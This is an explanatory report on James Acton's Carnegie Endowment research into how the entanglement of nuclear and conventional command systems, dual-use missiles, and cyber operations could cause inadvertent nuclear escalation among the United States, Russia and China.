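# James Acton and the Carnegie Endowment on nuclear–conventional entanglement and cyber attacks on nuclear command systems

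## How strikes on shared command systems could start a nuclear war

James Acton co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. He argues that a conventional war between the United States and Russia or China could become a nuclear war that neither side had chosen. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, in which military operations or threats make a war worse although nobody meant them to.

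Acton's argument starts with command, control, communication and intelligence (C3I) systems, which leaders use to learn of attacks and direct their forces. These systems include early-warning satellites, ground-based radars, radio transmitters, communication satellites and the aircraft that relay orders. Much of this equipment is dual-use, meaning that it serves both nuclear and conventional operations, so an enemy trying to win a conventional war has a reason to attack it. Such an attack also leaves the victim less able to detect a nuclear strike or order one, and the victim has to guess whether the attacker meant to weaken its conventional operations or its nuclear ones.

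Acton calls the wider condition entanglement. In *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao define it as interaction between the nuclear and non-nuclear domains. This includes non-nuclear weapons that threaten nuclear forces or their C3I, command systems with both kinds of mission, missiles and aircraft that can carry either kind of warhead, and nuclear and conventional units that share a base. Some scholars prefer a narrower definition that leaves out the use of conventional forces to disarm a nuclear opponent. Under that definition, entanglement results from how a state builds and organises its own forces, so the state could in principle undo it. Acton's definition also counts the threat from an enemy's non-nuclear weapons, so a state's entanglement depends partly on forces it doesn't control.

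### Why the three states share their systems

The United States, Russia and China do not seem to have mixed their nuclear and conventional systems as a matter of nuclear strategy. American early-warning satellites originally watched for nuclear missiles. During the 1991 Gulf War they also detected launches of Iraq's short-range Scuds, and the Pentagon went on to develop a new generation of satellites with such missiles in mind, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Russia keeps its strategic submarines and bombers at the same bases as ordinary ships and aircraft. *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a Carnegie volume with one chapter by Russian specialists and one by Chinese specialists, attributes this to economy and administrative convenience. Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who wrote the Chinese chapter, say that protecting conventional forces was not China's reason for mixing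 them with nuclear ones. China is now finding that the mixing does help protect them, and is reluctant to undo it.

It is unclear how much of China's command system serves both nuclear and conventional forces. In *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (2018), Acton judged that the system almost certainly contains some shared equipment, citing air-defence radars that help protect both kinds of forces. A month earlier, he had written with Li and Zhao only that it might. Zhao and Li found no consensus among Chinese experts. The evidence of dual use is stronger for Russia, whose early-warning radars also track objects in orbit and so could help it attack satellites.

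Separating nuclear and conventional command to reduce this risk would require two complete systems, which would cost a great deal. Acton (2018) also notes in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* that if an incoming missile might carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, nobody can say which warning system should handle it.

Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, gives four reasons why the danger is growing. First, non-nuclear weapons have improved. Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons and precise conventional missiles now threaten equipment that generally only a nuclear weapon could have hit during the Cold War. Second, the American C3I system, and probably the Russian and Chinese ones too, increasingly relies on dual-use equipment. Third, cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American system with fewer backups, though outsiders know too little to say whether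 the same happened in Russia and China. Fourth, all three militaries are developing ways of fighting a conventional war that involve attacking the other side's C3I. This fourth reason is especially important because vulnerable satellites would be far less of a danger if nobody planned to attack them.

Together these trends make what Acton calls an incidental attack more likely. In such an attack, a state deliberately uses non-nuclear means against an opponent's dual-use C3I to undermine its conventional operations, but also degrades its nuclear command system as a side effect.

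### From a conventional strike to nuclear use

Analysts first took entanglement seriously in the 1980s, with a US–Soviet war in mind. When the debate revived, nearly all the participants were American, and they wrote mostly about the danger of American strikes in a war with China. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) also considered Chinese or Russian strikes on American systems. He identified three routes to nuclear use: crisis instability, which was already familiar, and misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window, which he presented as new.

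Crisis instability is the pressure to use nuclear weapons, or to ready them, for fear of losing them to an enemy first strike. The concept applies to Russia and China. Acton and colleagues note that both already fear a disarming strike, and increasingly a non-nuclear one, with American missile defences intercepting any surviving missiles they launched in response. If American forces bombed Russian early-warning radars to stop Russia from targeting American satellites, Moscow would lose part of its view of incoming missiles and have no way of knowing that the satellites were the reason. It could mistake the attack for the start of a disarming strike.

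Russia might then disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or issue nuclear threats to make the United States stop. If the United States had attacked its early-warning satellites, Russia might even begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles, so that it could fire them at very short notice if its radars detected a nuclear strike or stopped working. In extreme circumstances, it might use a few nuclear weapons to terrify Washington into backing down. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so it would be more likely to disperse its missiles. But a state would also do that before a nuclear attack, and Washington could mistake the move for preparation for one.

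This route to nuclear war usually requires two misreadings. The target mistakes a conventional strike for an attack on its nuclear deterrent, and the attacker then mistakes the target's precautions for preparations to fire. Other American operations can also make China fear that its deterrent is under attack. A hunt for Chinese attack submarines looks much like a hunt for the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and American forces might hit a nuclear-armed missile that they believed was conventional.

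The United States has little reason, for now, to fear that Russia or China could disarm it, but misinterpreted warning could start a nuclear war even without that fear. In this scenario, China or Russia attacks American dual-use C3I for conventional reasons, and Washington wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack is coming. Washington might expect only a limited attack, in which an adversary fires a handful of nuclear weapons to frighten the United States out of the war. The adversary would want to disable American missile defences first.

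The damage-limitation window could put pressure on Washington to act even if it believed that no nuclear attack was imminent. Damage limitation, an acknowledged part of American nuclear strategy, means destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch and intercepting the rest. It depends on delicate surveillance and early-warning equipment, which finds mobile missiles and cues interceptors. If China began to degrade that equipment in a conventional war, American leaders might fear losing their chance to limit the damage before the war turned nuclear, if it ever did. Acton adds that fear of such interference could have the same effect, so the pressure could build before either side had attacked.

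Either of these routes could lead the United States to use nuclear weapons, and Acton thinks a limited strike meant to scare the opponent is more likely than an attempt to disarm it. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration threatened to consider a nuclear response to attacks on U.S. nuclear command systems. Less extreme steps are more probable, such as a nuclear threat, or conventional strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia or China to protect the remaining C3I. If the United States had until then avoided bombing the enemy's interior to keep the war limited, such strikes would end that restraint.

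### Blinding the early-warning satellites

Acton uses early-warning satellites as his worked example. In a war over Taiwan or in the Baltic region fought only with conventional weapons, China or Russia might fire ballistic missiles at bases and ports, and American missile defences in the region might keep shooting them down. Zhao and Li explain that regional defences can protect a larger area when they have more warning, and that satellites generally give earlier warning than land-based radars. China or Russia would therefore have a sound conventional reason to disable the satellites with non-nuclear weapons.

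An attacker would not have to disable many satellites to impair US nuclear command and control. In February 2018, Acton counted six satellites for detecting a nuclear attack and four for communicating with nuclear forces under US plans at the time, backed by a handful of ground stations and aircraft. The Air Force announced that same year that it would move to a successor line of warning satellites. In 2014, General William Shelton, then in charge of the US military's space command, publicly acknowledged that losing a single early-warning satellite could leave the country unable to watch continuously for all potential launches of enemy nuclear missiles.

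The satellites that cue regional defences also cue the American homeland defences, which exist to stop a small nuclear attack. An enemy preparing such an attack would begin by disabling the same satellites. Acton describes the American view of a strike on them in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*: "from our perspective, it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war." The damage-limitation window also matters here, because damage limitation requires the lost satellites. Zhao and Li warn that the United States, able to see less after such a strike, might mistake a Chinese exercise or an ordinary movement of missile units for the start of a nuclear attack, and strike first.

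The reasoning about what would follow an attack is persuasive. It is more doubtful that the attack would happen, and Acton and his colleagues disagree about this. Acton holds that China and Russia would have strong incentives to strike American early-warning systems. Some Chinese experts have argued for destroying the satellites in a war over Taiwan, but Zhao and Li think the United States probably overestimates how likely China is to use anti-satellite weapons at all. The Russian contributors, Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, expect early-warning satellites to remain untouched in a non-nuclear war, though they say nobody can be certain. They may differ from Acton partly because they have a different stage of the war in mind. In Acton's scenario, the attacker strikes the satellites once its missiles are failing and defeat is in sight, when it might accept a risk it had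 refused in the first week.

New weapons could widen the list of targets. In 2019 Acton thought that only one of the large American early-warning radars, at Fylingdales in Britain, was likely to play a significant part in defence against conventional missiles, and so to be at risk of incidental attack. Longer-range conventional missiles would give other radars that role. Similarly, if the United States fielded conventional boost-glide weapons, which manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere below the view of most radars, Russian and possibly Chinese satellites would become the best means of spotting them. The United States would then have a reason to attack those satellites in a conventional war.

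### How far the argument holds

In a preface added after the article was published, Acton writes that neither Russia nor China is in danger of losing its ability to retaliate, and that US damage-limitation operations "would almost certainly prove ineffective". He saw that readers might take the article's damage-limitation window to mean that the United States could destroy enough of either country's arsenal to protect itself. The United States still plans for such operations, and in a large war its leaders might be unwilling to give up the option, partly because politicians may not understand how badly it would work.

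The preface keeps this route to nuclear war plausible, but only by attributing the pressure to a president's exaggerated idea of a capability. An analyst could estimate pressure from a real capability by comparing forces, but nobody can measure the exaggeration beforehand, and a president with good advisers might not feel the pressure at all. Misinterpreted warning does not have this weakness because it requires only that Washington think a limited nuclear strike possible.

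More broadly, most Russian and Chinese experts doubt that wars escalate by accident. The Russian contributors to the 2017 volume describe a "visceral assumption" among their country's strategists that any decision to use force, including nuclear weapons, would be rational. These strategists consider nuclear war very unlikely because it would devastate everyone, so nobody would consciously start one. Zhao and Li, who reviewed Chinese publications, interviewed experts and held a closed roundtable, also found a traditional belief in China that top commanders can control the course of a war. China has had little experience that might weaken this belief, having had only one nuclear crisis of its own, the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union. Some Chinese experts also suspect that Americans talk about escalation risks to hold back China's military modernisation.

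Chinese experts argue that because China cannot disarm the United States, an attack on US warning satellites would make no sense as the prelude to a nuclear first strike, and that Americans should recognize this. Zhao and Li answer that this argument overlooks a nuclear strike meant to scare the United States rather than disarm it. They add that Chinese experts have complete faith in China's no-first-use pledge and underestimate how much foreigners doubt it.

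Acton replies that believing inadvertent escalation is improbable makes it more probable. Leaders who hold this belief see no need for precautions in peacetime. In wartime they are more likely to assume the worst about an ambiguous event. If they think nothing escalates by accident, they will conclude that bombs that hit a radar were aimed at the nuclear deterrent. This is a good reason not to take comfort from Russian and Chinese confidence, but it doesn't show how likely escalation is. History doesn't settle the matter either. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov write that sheer luck saved the world at several points in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. A sceptic can point out that the superpowers stopped short of direct war in that crisis and in every other one on the Russians' list. Mutual misunderstanding, at least, has hardly eased. Zhao (2026) finds in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that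 widening gaps in perception still shape nuclear relations between China and the United States more than deliberate design does.

### China's move towards launch on warning

China's position on launch under attack has changed a good deal since 2019, when Acton wrote that it appeared to be contemplating this posture, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. He thought Beijing more likely to adopt it during a crisis than to keep it up every day. A state that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating can still do so after losing its radars, but one that plans to launch under attack needs them to fire in time. An American strike on shared Chinese warning systems could therefore leave Beijing feeling that it must use its nuclear weapons or lose them.

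China has since put much of the necessary equipment in place. The Pentagon's December 2025 annual report describes an "early warning counterstrike" capability. According to Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, the report says that China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, with an alert reaching a command centre within three to four minutes. It adds that large radars can probably confirm the missile in time for China to fire back before the warheads arrive. The Pentagon also believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, which need little preparation. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to corroborate that number, though the Pentagon may have other sources. The Washington Times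 (2025) reports that China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, which the Pentagon took as a sign that China could launch from many silos at once.

This is stronger evidence of capability than anything Acton had in 2019, but it is weaker as evidence of what China has decided. In a passage quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, the Pentagon says that China "probably made progress" in 2024 and will keep refining the capability through the decade. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, already sees China revising its doctrine. Gorgoń's evidence is more the sensors and the chain of command than the number of warheads, which Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put at about 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. Beijing admits no change, and a defence ministry spokesperson repeated the no-first-use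 policy in June 2026, in China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026). Strictly speaking, the pledge is compatible with launch on warning, which would answer an enemy launch, but a launch prompted by a false alarm would be a first strike.

How well China guards against false alarms therefore matters, and specialists disagree about it. The United States and Russia require two physically different kinds of sensor, satellites and radars, to confirm an attack. Korda thinks China is building something similar, if the Pentagon is right. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, agree that China has both kinds of sensor but doubt that it requires separate confirmation from each. They find that Chinese military researchers put speed first and want to merge data from many sensors into a single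 assessment, often with machine learning. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence found that the writers were concerned mainly with missing a real attack (a false negative).

Richter and Tom concede that nobody can judge this with high confidence from open sources. If they are right, though, the kind of incidental attack Acton described is more dangerous in China's case than he could have known in 2019. A system that merges radar and satellite data keeps working when one kind of sensor fails. After an American strike on the radars, it could continue producing assessments, and the officers reading them might not be able to tell that the system was now relying on satellite data alone.

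## Mistaking conventional weapons for nuclear ones before launch

Missiles and aircraft can cause the same kind of confusion as shared radars and satellites, because many can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and others closely resemble a model that carries the other kind. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) examines what happens when an enemy mistakes a conventional weapon for a nuclear one (a false positive) or a nuclear weapon for a conventional one (a false negative).

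Acton is mainly concerned with mistakes made before launch. He defines launch as the moment when a weapon starts moving towards its target after a decision to use it. A mobile missile launches when it leaves its launcher, so its truck can spend weeks in the countryside before launch. An aircraft launches at take-off if its commanders have already decided on an attack, or in mid-air if they decide later.

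Most of the earlier debate was about weapons already in flight. Pessimists feared that Russia might mistake an incoming conventional cruise missile for a nuclear one and fire back. Optimists replied that a small attack would not endanger Russia's deterrent, so Moscow would have no reason to hurry. Acton thinks that ambiguity before launch is probably more dangerous, partly because it can last much longer. Leaders who have only minutes can do little except wait or order a nuclear response. If they have days or weeks, they can also disperse their forces, issue threats or bomb the suspicious missiles. They are more likely to take these steps because they fall short of nuclear use.

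False negatives also matter more before launch. If a state fails to recognise a nuclear missile in flight, the explosion will soon reveal the mistake, and any escalation will be a response to the explosion. Before launch, the same mistake could lead a state to ignore a nuclear threat or to attack nuclear forces unknowingly. Finally, more countries face the problem before launch. In 2020 only the United States and Russia could order a nuclear response before incoming warheads landed, while even North Korea's air-defence radars could detect American bombers nearby. China's new early-warning network has since narrowed this difference, but it remains for India, Pakistan and North Korea.

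### How the mistakes happen

Intelligence analysts first need to know which warheads exist for a weapon. They seldom get direct evidence, because states no longer test missiles with live nuclear warheads and often store the warheads elsewhere in peacetime. Even when analysts know the designs, they may not be able to tell two models apart. In 1978, American analysts could not tell from surveillance flights over Cuba whether newly arrived Soviet MiG-23s were the conventional export model or one with a nuclear role. The models differed in engine parts and weapon fittings that aerial photographs did not show. The analysts remained uncertain until February 1979, when Cuba's armed forces magazine printed good pictures of the aircraft, which turned out to be the conventional model.

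Better photographs may not show whether a truly dual-use weapon has a nuclear warhead. Russia bases several such weapons in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, alongside a site with triple fencing and partly buried bunkers that looks suitable for nuclear warheads. Russia could store warheads there, but the bunkers don't prove that it does.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 produced mistakes in both directions. The Soviet Union had sent Cuba two kinds of coastal-defence cruise missile with nearly identical airframes. One was conventional, and the other came with about 80 nuclear warheads. American analysts correctly identified conventional missiles at four sites. The nuclear missiles were still in crates, and the analysts assumed that they were conventional too. The US military therefore planned an invasion without knowing that these nuclear weapons were in Cuba.

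American leaders made the opposite mistake about Soviet fighters. US intelligence never detected a nuclear warhead in Cuba, but officials knew that warheads were easy to hide. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, assumed that the Soviet aircraft on the island had them. They were right about the IL-28 bombers but wrong about the MiG-21 fighters. President Kennedy doubted that Moscow would let a nuclear war begin in such a "half-assed way".

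Acton considers their assumption militarily reasonable, since missing a nuclear weapon would usually do more harm than seeing one that isn't there. He adds that people tend to give bad possibilities too much weight. But assuming the worst protects leaders only when they know they are uncertain. McNamara and Taylor knew the evidence about the fighters was thin, but nobody had given them a reason to wonder about the cruise missiles. Acton thinks leaders who recognise their uncertainty are less likely to escalate inadvertently and may be more reluctant to attack.

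### American, Russian and Chinese practice

Every American and Russian aircraft with a nuclear mission also has a conventional one. This causes little confusion in peacetime because the United States has not flown live nuclear warheads on combat aircraft outside a crisis or conflict since 1968, and Russia reportedly has a similar policy. In a war, either country might load some aircraft with nuclear weapons while identical ones flew conventional missions. To tell them apart, an observer would have to track each plane from the moment of loading, possibly after losing some of its satellites.

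Russia adds to the problem with dual-use ground-launched missiles, and with ships that carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. The United States has no dual-use ground-launched missiles, but in 2020 it was seeking a nuclear cruise missile that it would probably put on submarines or surface ships that carried only conventional weapons at the time.

In 2020, China appeared to keep its nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades at separate bases. Acton examined whether they might still mix in a war. A 1991 treaty had confined Soviet mobile intercontinental missiles to areas the size of a circle with a 200-kilometre radius. If Chinese launchers stayed within 200 kilometres of their bases, nuclear and conventional versions of the same missile could meet only where their bases were less than 400 kilometres apart. He found one pair of brigades that might be close enough. But Chinese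 missiles travel much farther for exercises, and a leaked 2004 Chinese military textbook describes moving conventional missiles from one theatre of war to another.

The DF-26, which China began to field in 2016, weakens this separation because it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead to targets at least 3,000 kilometres away. In his interview with Ploughshares, Acton used it to illustrate both errors. If China deployed conventional DF-26s and American intelligence thought they were nuclear, the United States would believe that China had brought nuclear weapons into the conflict. If the missiles were nuclear and the United States thought they were conventional, American forces might hunt them down and destroy part of China's nuclear arsenal.

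In 2020, Acton could not tell whether China would create separate nuclear and conventional DF-26 brigades or give each brigade both roles. The number of missiles has since grown. The Pentagon estimated that China had 300 launchers for intermediate-range missiles, the class that includes the DF-26, in 2025. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that this was 50 more than a year earlier. The Washington Times reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency regards the DF-26 as China's only nuclear-capable system with a swappable warhead. The agency warned that mixing nuclear and conventional forces could cause inadvertent escalation.

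In a table in the same Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, Kristensen and colleagues mark the first DF-26 brigade, at Xinyang, as having a nuclear role. The brigade could also have a conventional role or be purely nuclear, so this does not settle Acton's question. They are unsure whether another brigade, at Changzhi, has the DF-26 or the longer-range DF-27.

### From a mistake to escalation

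Misidentifying a weapon can lead a state to misjudge its opponent's intentions. If one side sends out nuclear-armed aircraft as a warning and the other thinks they are conventionally armed, the first side may conclude that its warning was ignored and carry out its threat. The United States would probably use its dual-use aircraft to send such a signal. Nuclear signals can also fail without misidentification. During the Berlin crisis of 1958–59, the Soviet Union deployed nuclear-armed missiles in East Germany, but President Eisenhower probably never knew.

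In a false positive, a state mistakes conventional weapons for nuclear ones and sees a nuclear threat that nobody has made. The mistake could make that state more cautious, but Acton worries more that it could lead to escalation. A state that does not expect others to misread its conventional forces is unlikely to explain their movements or keep them away from especially sensitive targets. If an opponent did misread them and dispersed its nuclear forces in response, the first state would see an unprovoked nuclear threat.

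Acton's best historical example comes from the last days of the 1973 war between Israel and a coalition of Arab states. On 24 October, the United States put its nuclear forces on alert, partly to warn Moscow against sending troops to Egypt. It had also detected radiation that seemed to come from a Soviet freighter, and believed the ship was taking nuclear warheads to Egypt. The CIA told President Nixon on 26 October that this was probable, but by 30 October called it only possible. Tests showed that the detector often registered radiation where there was none, and neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has acknowledged such a shipment. Acton concludes that there were probably no warheads. The American alert may have led Moscow to issue a preliminary order to some of its missile forces.

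Misidentification can also lead a state to approve an operation whose dangers it has underestimated, such as a strike on nuclear-armed DF-26s that it believes are conventional. The planned invasion of Cuba carried a similar risk, although Acton says that American leaders probably knew about short-range nuclear rockets on the island and expected that Soviet troops might use them. The cruise missiles could also have hit American ships and the naval base at Guantánamo Bay, which would have made a nuclear exchange harder to confine to Cuba.

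Two of Acton's other cases are weaker because it is unclear what the other side believed. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain and Germany and described them as "atomic-capable". That was true of the type, but these aircraft lacked the modifications needed to carry an atomic bomb. Soviet leaders could have seen the deployment as a real nuclear threat or as a bluff. In 2017, American B-1B bombers flew near Korea as a conventional show of resolve. The United States had ended the B-1B's nuclear role in 1994 and later altered the bombers so that they could not carry nuclear weapons. North Korea still called one exercise a "nuclear bomb dropping drill", though this may have been propaganda.

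None of these episodes ended in nuclear use. They show that states misidentify weapons fairly often, even in peacetime, but provide much less evidence of how often such errors cause escalation. The 1973 alert is the clearest case of a false positive contributing to a military response, but the error came from an unreliable detector, not from a missile or aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The peaceful outcomes are not very reassuring, since none of the cases took place during a large conventional war between nuclear powers, when Acton expects identification to be hardest.

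### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Acton wrote in 2020 that estimating the likelihood of such escalation was extremely difficult, if not impossible. A later Carnegie exercise supports his view. For *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), Kwong, Bartoux and Acton held three workshops in 2024 on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Thirty-six forecasters, nuclear specialists and other experts took part. Participants in each workshop considered four invented crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the chances of escalation through successive stages, up to a nuclear attack on an American state.

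Dual-use weapons were mostly in the background, but one scenario depended on mistaken identity. A private jet loses cockpit power and strays towards North Korea along nearly the same route that American B-2 bombers had flown two days earlier. North Korea shoots it down and announces that it has destroyed an American bomber.

The exercise did not isolate the effect of warhead ambiguity, and the estimates varied too widely to support any overall figure. For one China scenario, participants' estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis occurred once a second, such a war would occur on average after eleven seconds by one expert's estimate and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

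Kwong and colleagues found more agreement about when an adversary might put its nuclear forces on alert. On average, the answers implied a 40 to 45 per cent probability that fewer than 100 people would have died by then. If alerts do come that early, Washington might have to judge whether a group of DF-26 launchers was carrying nuclear or conventional warheads while there was still a good chance of stopping the fighting.

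### Why ambiguous weapons persist, and what could be done

Acton would like nuclear-armed states to reconsider missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, but does not expect them to give up many. One such missile costs much less than two separate ones, while the danger of a mistake is invisible in peacetime and nobody can put a credible price on it in a procurement study. In what Acton calls a rare exception, Congress refused to pay for conventional warheads on Trident submarine missiles under George W. Bush, partly because Russia might have mistaken them for nuclear ones in flight.

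Some states may also value the confusion, because an enemy that cannot tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones may hesitate to attack either. Some Americans suspect that Beijing planned this protection, but Zhao and Li consider it an unintended benefit. China's use of separate brigades for nuclear and conventional missiles supports their view, though a DF-26 brigade with both roles would not. Acton accepts that a state could weigh the risks accurately and still choose ambiguity. But deliberately keeping Washington uncertain could backfire if it led China to disperse its nuclear missiles along with its conventional ones, earlier than it otherwise would.

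His proposals are therefore modest, and the United States could adopt some of them alone. Pentagon officials would receive a formal assessment of the escalation risks before buying a new kind of ambiguous weapon, and before approving a strike with or against one. Analysts would have to state how confident they were about the warheads on any target. In 1962, this requirement would have helped more with the fighters than with the cruise missiles, because the analysts had no doubts about the cruise missiles.

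Acton also wants the three states to declare whether each type of missile and aircraft is nuclear, conventional or dual-use. This would remove some uncertainty about designs, but even an honest declaration that the DF-26 is dual-use would not reveal what a particular launcher was carrying. The states could also explain how their nuclear-armed units differ from conventional ones, for example in their support vehicles, though China and Russia might fear that this would help the United States find and destroy their nuclear forces. In a crisis, Washington could announce that none of its aircraft carried nuclear weapons, if that were true. An enemy might not believe it, since Acton himself observes, when discussing nuclear threats, that words alone are not very convincing.

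His most ambitious proposal is an agreement not to acquire ambiguous intercontinental-range missiles. No nuclear-armed state appeared to have such a missile in 2020, and Acton told Ploughshares that preventing a new capability is easier than rolling back an existing one. He foresaw that China and Russia might see the ban as favouring the United States, and suggested pairing it with something they wanted.

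The ban may now be harder to negotiate. According to Erickson (2025), the Pentagon assesses that China has fielded a conventional version of the DF-27 with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, which the Pentagon classes as an intercontinental missile. A conventional intercontinental missile is ambiguous only if it has a nuclear version or resembles a nuclear missile. But the Pentagon's previous annual report discussed the DF-27 as a possible carrier of nuclear warheads, according to California Insider. The latest edition concentrates on new information, as Korda explains, so an omission would not show that the Pentagon had changed its mind. If a nuclear version exists, Acton's proposed agreement would require China to give up or alter a weapon already in service.

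## What cyber operations add to the danger

A cyber operation can disable an early-warning system or reveal where an enemy keeps its missiles without visibly damaging any satellite, radar or launcher. The victim has even less evidence to interpret than after a missile strike. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) distinguishes cyber espionage, which takes data from a computer system without otherwise damaging it, from cyberattacks, which undermine the system's operation, usually by corrupting its data or making them unavailable. Nuclear networks are almost certainly among the most secure in the world, but technical experts broadly agree that perfect security is impossible.

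### How cyber operations differ from other weapons

Acton identifies six differences that bear on escalation. One is that espionage inside a command system might yield information available from no other source, such as the current positions of mobile missiles. An intruder in the right network might follow an opponent's forces all the time, while no practical fleet of high-resolution satellites in low orbit could watch one place continuously. The opponent could reduce the risk by not tracking its own launchers, or use the intrusion to feed the intruder false positions.

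Cyber weapons can also give decision-makers false information. When a bomb destroys a radar, the radar's owner generally knows it is under attack. After a well-designed cyberattack, the same loss may look like a malfunction, or the screens may show that all is well. The United States and Israel reportedly built the Stuxnet virus to destroy centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The virus also produced reassuring readings, which made it harder for the operators to find out why the machines were failing.

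The effects of a cyber operation are harder to predict than those of a bomb. Planners can estimate the chance that a missile will miss and hit a nearby building. To predict where malicious software (malware) will spread, they need detailed intelligence about the target network and everything connected to it, and they can't easily check that this intelligence is complete. They usually can't test the malware on the real target either, because a defender who discovers it can fix the flaw that it exploits.

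States may plant malware in peacetime and leave it dormant for a future war. A defender who finds it before it is used must work out who planted it. Cyberattacks are also easier to conceal than other attacks, so leaders may approve them more readily. It takes time to establish whether malware is meant for spying or sabotage, and even if the defender is confident that it is meant for spying, the intruder could use the same weakness to bring in something destructive.

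### Fear of a disarming cyberattack

These properties make cyber tools attractive for damage limitation. Espionage could help an attacker find missiles to destroy before launch, and a cyberattack could blind the early-warning system just before the strikes. An earlier example of the idea is Canopy Wing, a secret American programme of the Cold War described in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016). An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about the programme, allegedly from a NATO source. Its reported methods included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give Soviet forces false orders.

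Acton calls it fanciful that a cyberattack could act as a "kill switch" and permanently shut down an adversary's nuclear command system, because the adversary could eventually find analogue or even non-electronic ways to order a launch. A state with a damage-limitation doctrine would like such a weapon, but at best it would have a "pause button" that delayed retaliation. A real cyber weapon would probably achieve less, since nuclear-armed states are likely to have several command systems and an attack would not affect them all equally. But even a partial delay would give the attacker more time to destroy missiles on the ground, and the surviving missiles might arrive in a less coordinated salvo that was easier to intercept.

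Even a weak cyber capability can cause crisis instability if the target believes it might work. This fear is hard to dispel. A state under missile attack would probably know it, and a false radar warning is disproved when no missiles arrive, but a sophisticated cyberattack might stay hidden until leaders tried to launch and couldn't. A state that thought its enemy skilled enough could therefore rationally conclude that it was under attack without having seen any sign of one. Acton argues that such a false positive requires no intrusion. In a crisis, an ageing component might fail, and the operators responsible for it would have a motive to blame hackers.

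The same fear could lead governments to weaken their safeguards in peacetime. Some might remove permissive action links, the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a hacker might use them to block an authorised launch. Others might delegate launch authority in advance, in case an attack cut off the national leadership. A commander in the field could then mistake a local communications failure for an attack, or fire in circumstances that the orders did not cover. Cyber threats make an especially dangerous form of delegation more likely, because the officers who can issue a launch order without electronic communications are relatively junior and numerous. Acton presents these steps as temptations and gives no example of a state that has taken either for this reason.

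How much Russia fears a cyberattack on its nuclear command is unclear. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov wrote in the 2017 Carnegie volume that Russia's strategic command systems are isolated and "in all probability, not vulnerable to cyber attacks". They considered the radio links to satellites, particularly early-warning satellites, more vulnerable. Sergey Rogov, an influential Russian scholar, said in 2016 that cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats because they could paralyse the entire command system. Acton also cites news reports that Russia has created cyber-defence units for its nuclear forces, which suggests its military does not rely on isolation alone.

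Isolation is difficult anyway. Physically separating a network does not guarantee its safety, and every nuclear-armed state except Britain has dual-use missiles or aircraft, which could link its nuclear and conventional networks. The exception for satellite links is also a large one, because losing early-warning satellites would be so alarming.

### Three ways to misread an intrusion

Acton identifies three more ways a state could wrongly conclude that an enemy was attacking its nuclear deterrent. In each case, the state that set events in motion might think its actions were fairly harmless.

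Cyber espionage could be mistaken for preparation for an attack. In a crisis, each side has a defensive reason to watch the other's nuclear forces for launch preparations, and may do so partly by breaking into the other's networks. If the target discovers the intrusion, it can't quickly tell whether the malware is meant to gather information or disable the system. China or Russia might conclude that the United States was preparing to block their retaliation. The United States might instead interpret a Russian or Chinese intrusion as the prelude to nuclear use, an example of misinterpreted warning.

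Finding an intruder in its command network would alarm a state even if it were certain that the intruder wanted only information. The state would know that at least some of its defences had failed, and might fear that the stolen data would guide an imminent attack. By contrast, a state that hides its missiles under camouflage generally doesn't learn whether a satellite has seen through it.

The second danger is that malware could spread by accident. A state might attack only the systems that run an enemy's conventional operations, but a design flaw, poor intelligence or a mistake could let the malware reach nuclear networks. The victim might then believe that the attacker had targeted those networks on purpose. The risk is probably highest where the same equipment serves both kinds of forces. An attacker that had tried to avoid nuclear systems might not understand why its opponent was suddenly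 dispersing its missiles.

Acton's remaining route involves a third country or group. China, Russia and North Korea all have incentives to penetrate American nuclear systems. If US officials found malware during a confrontation with one of them, they might not know whose it was. Investigators become more accurate with time, but they may not have much of it in a crisis, and leaders may feel they have to assume the immediate opponent is responsible. Cold War strategists sometimes imagined China provoking a "catalytic" war by firing on one superpower and letting the other superpower take the blame. Acton considers that fear absurd but thinks a cyber operation could produce the same result by accident.

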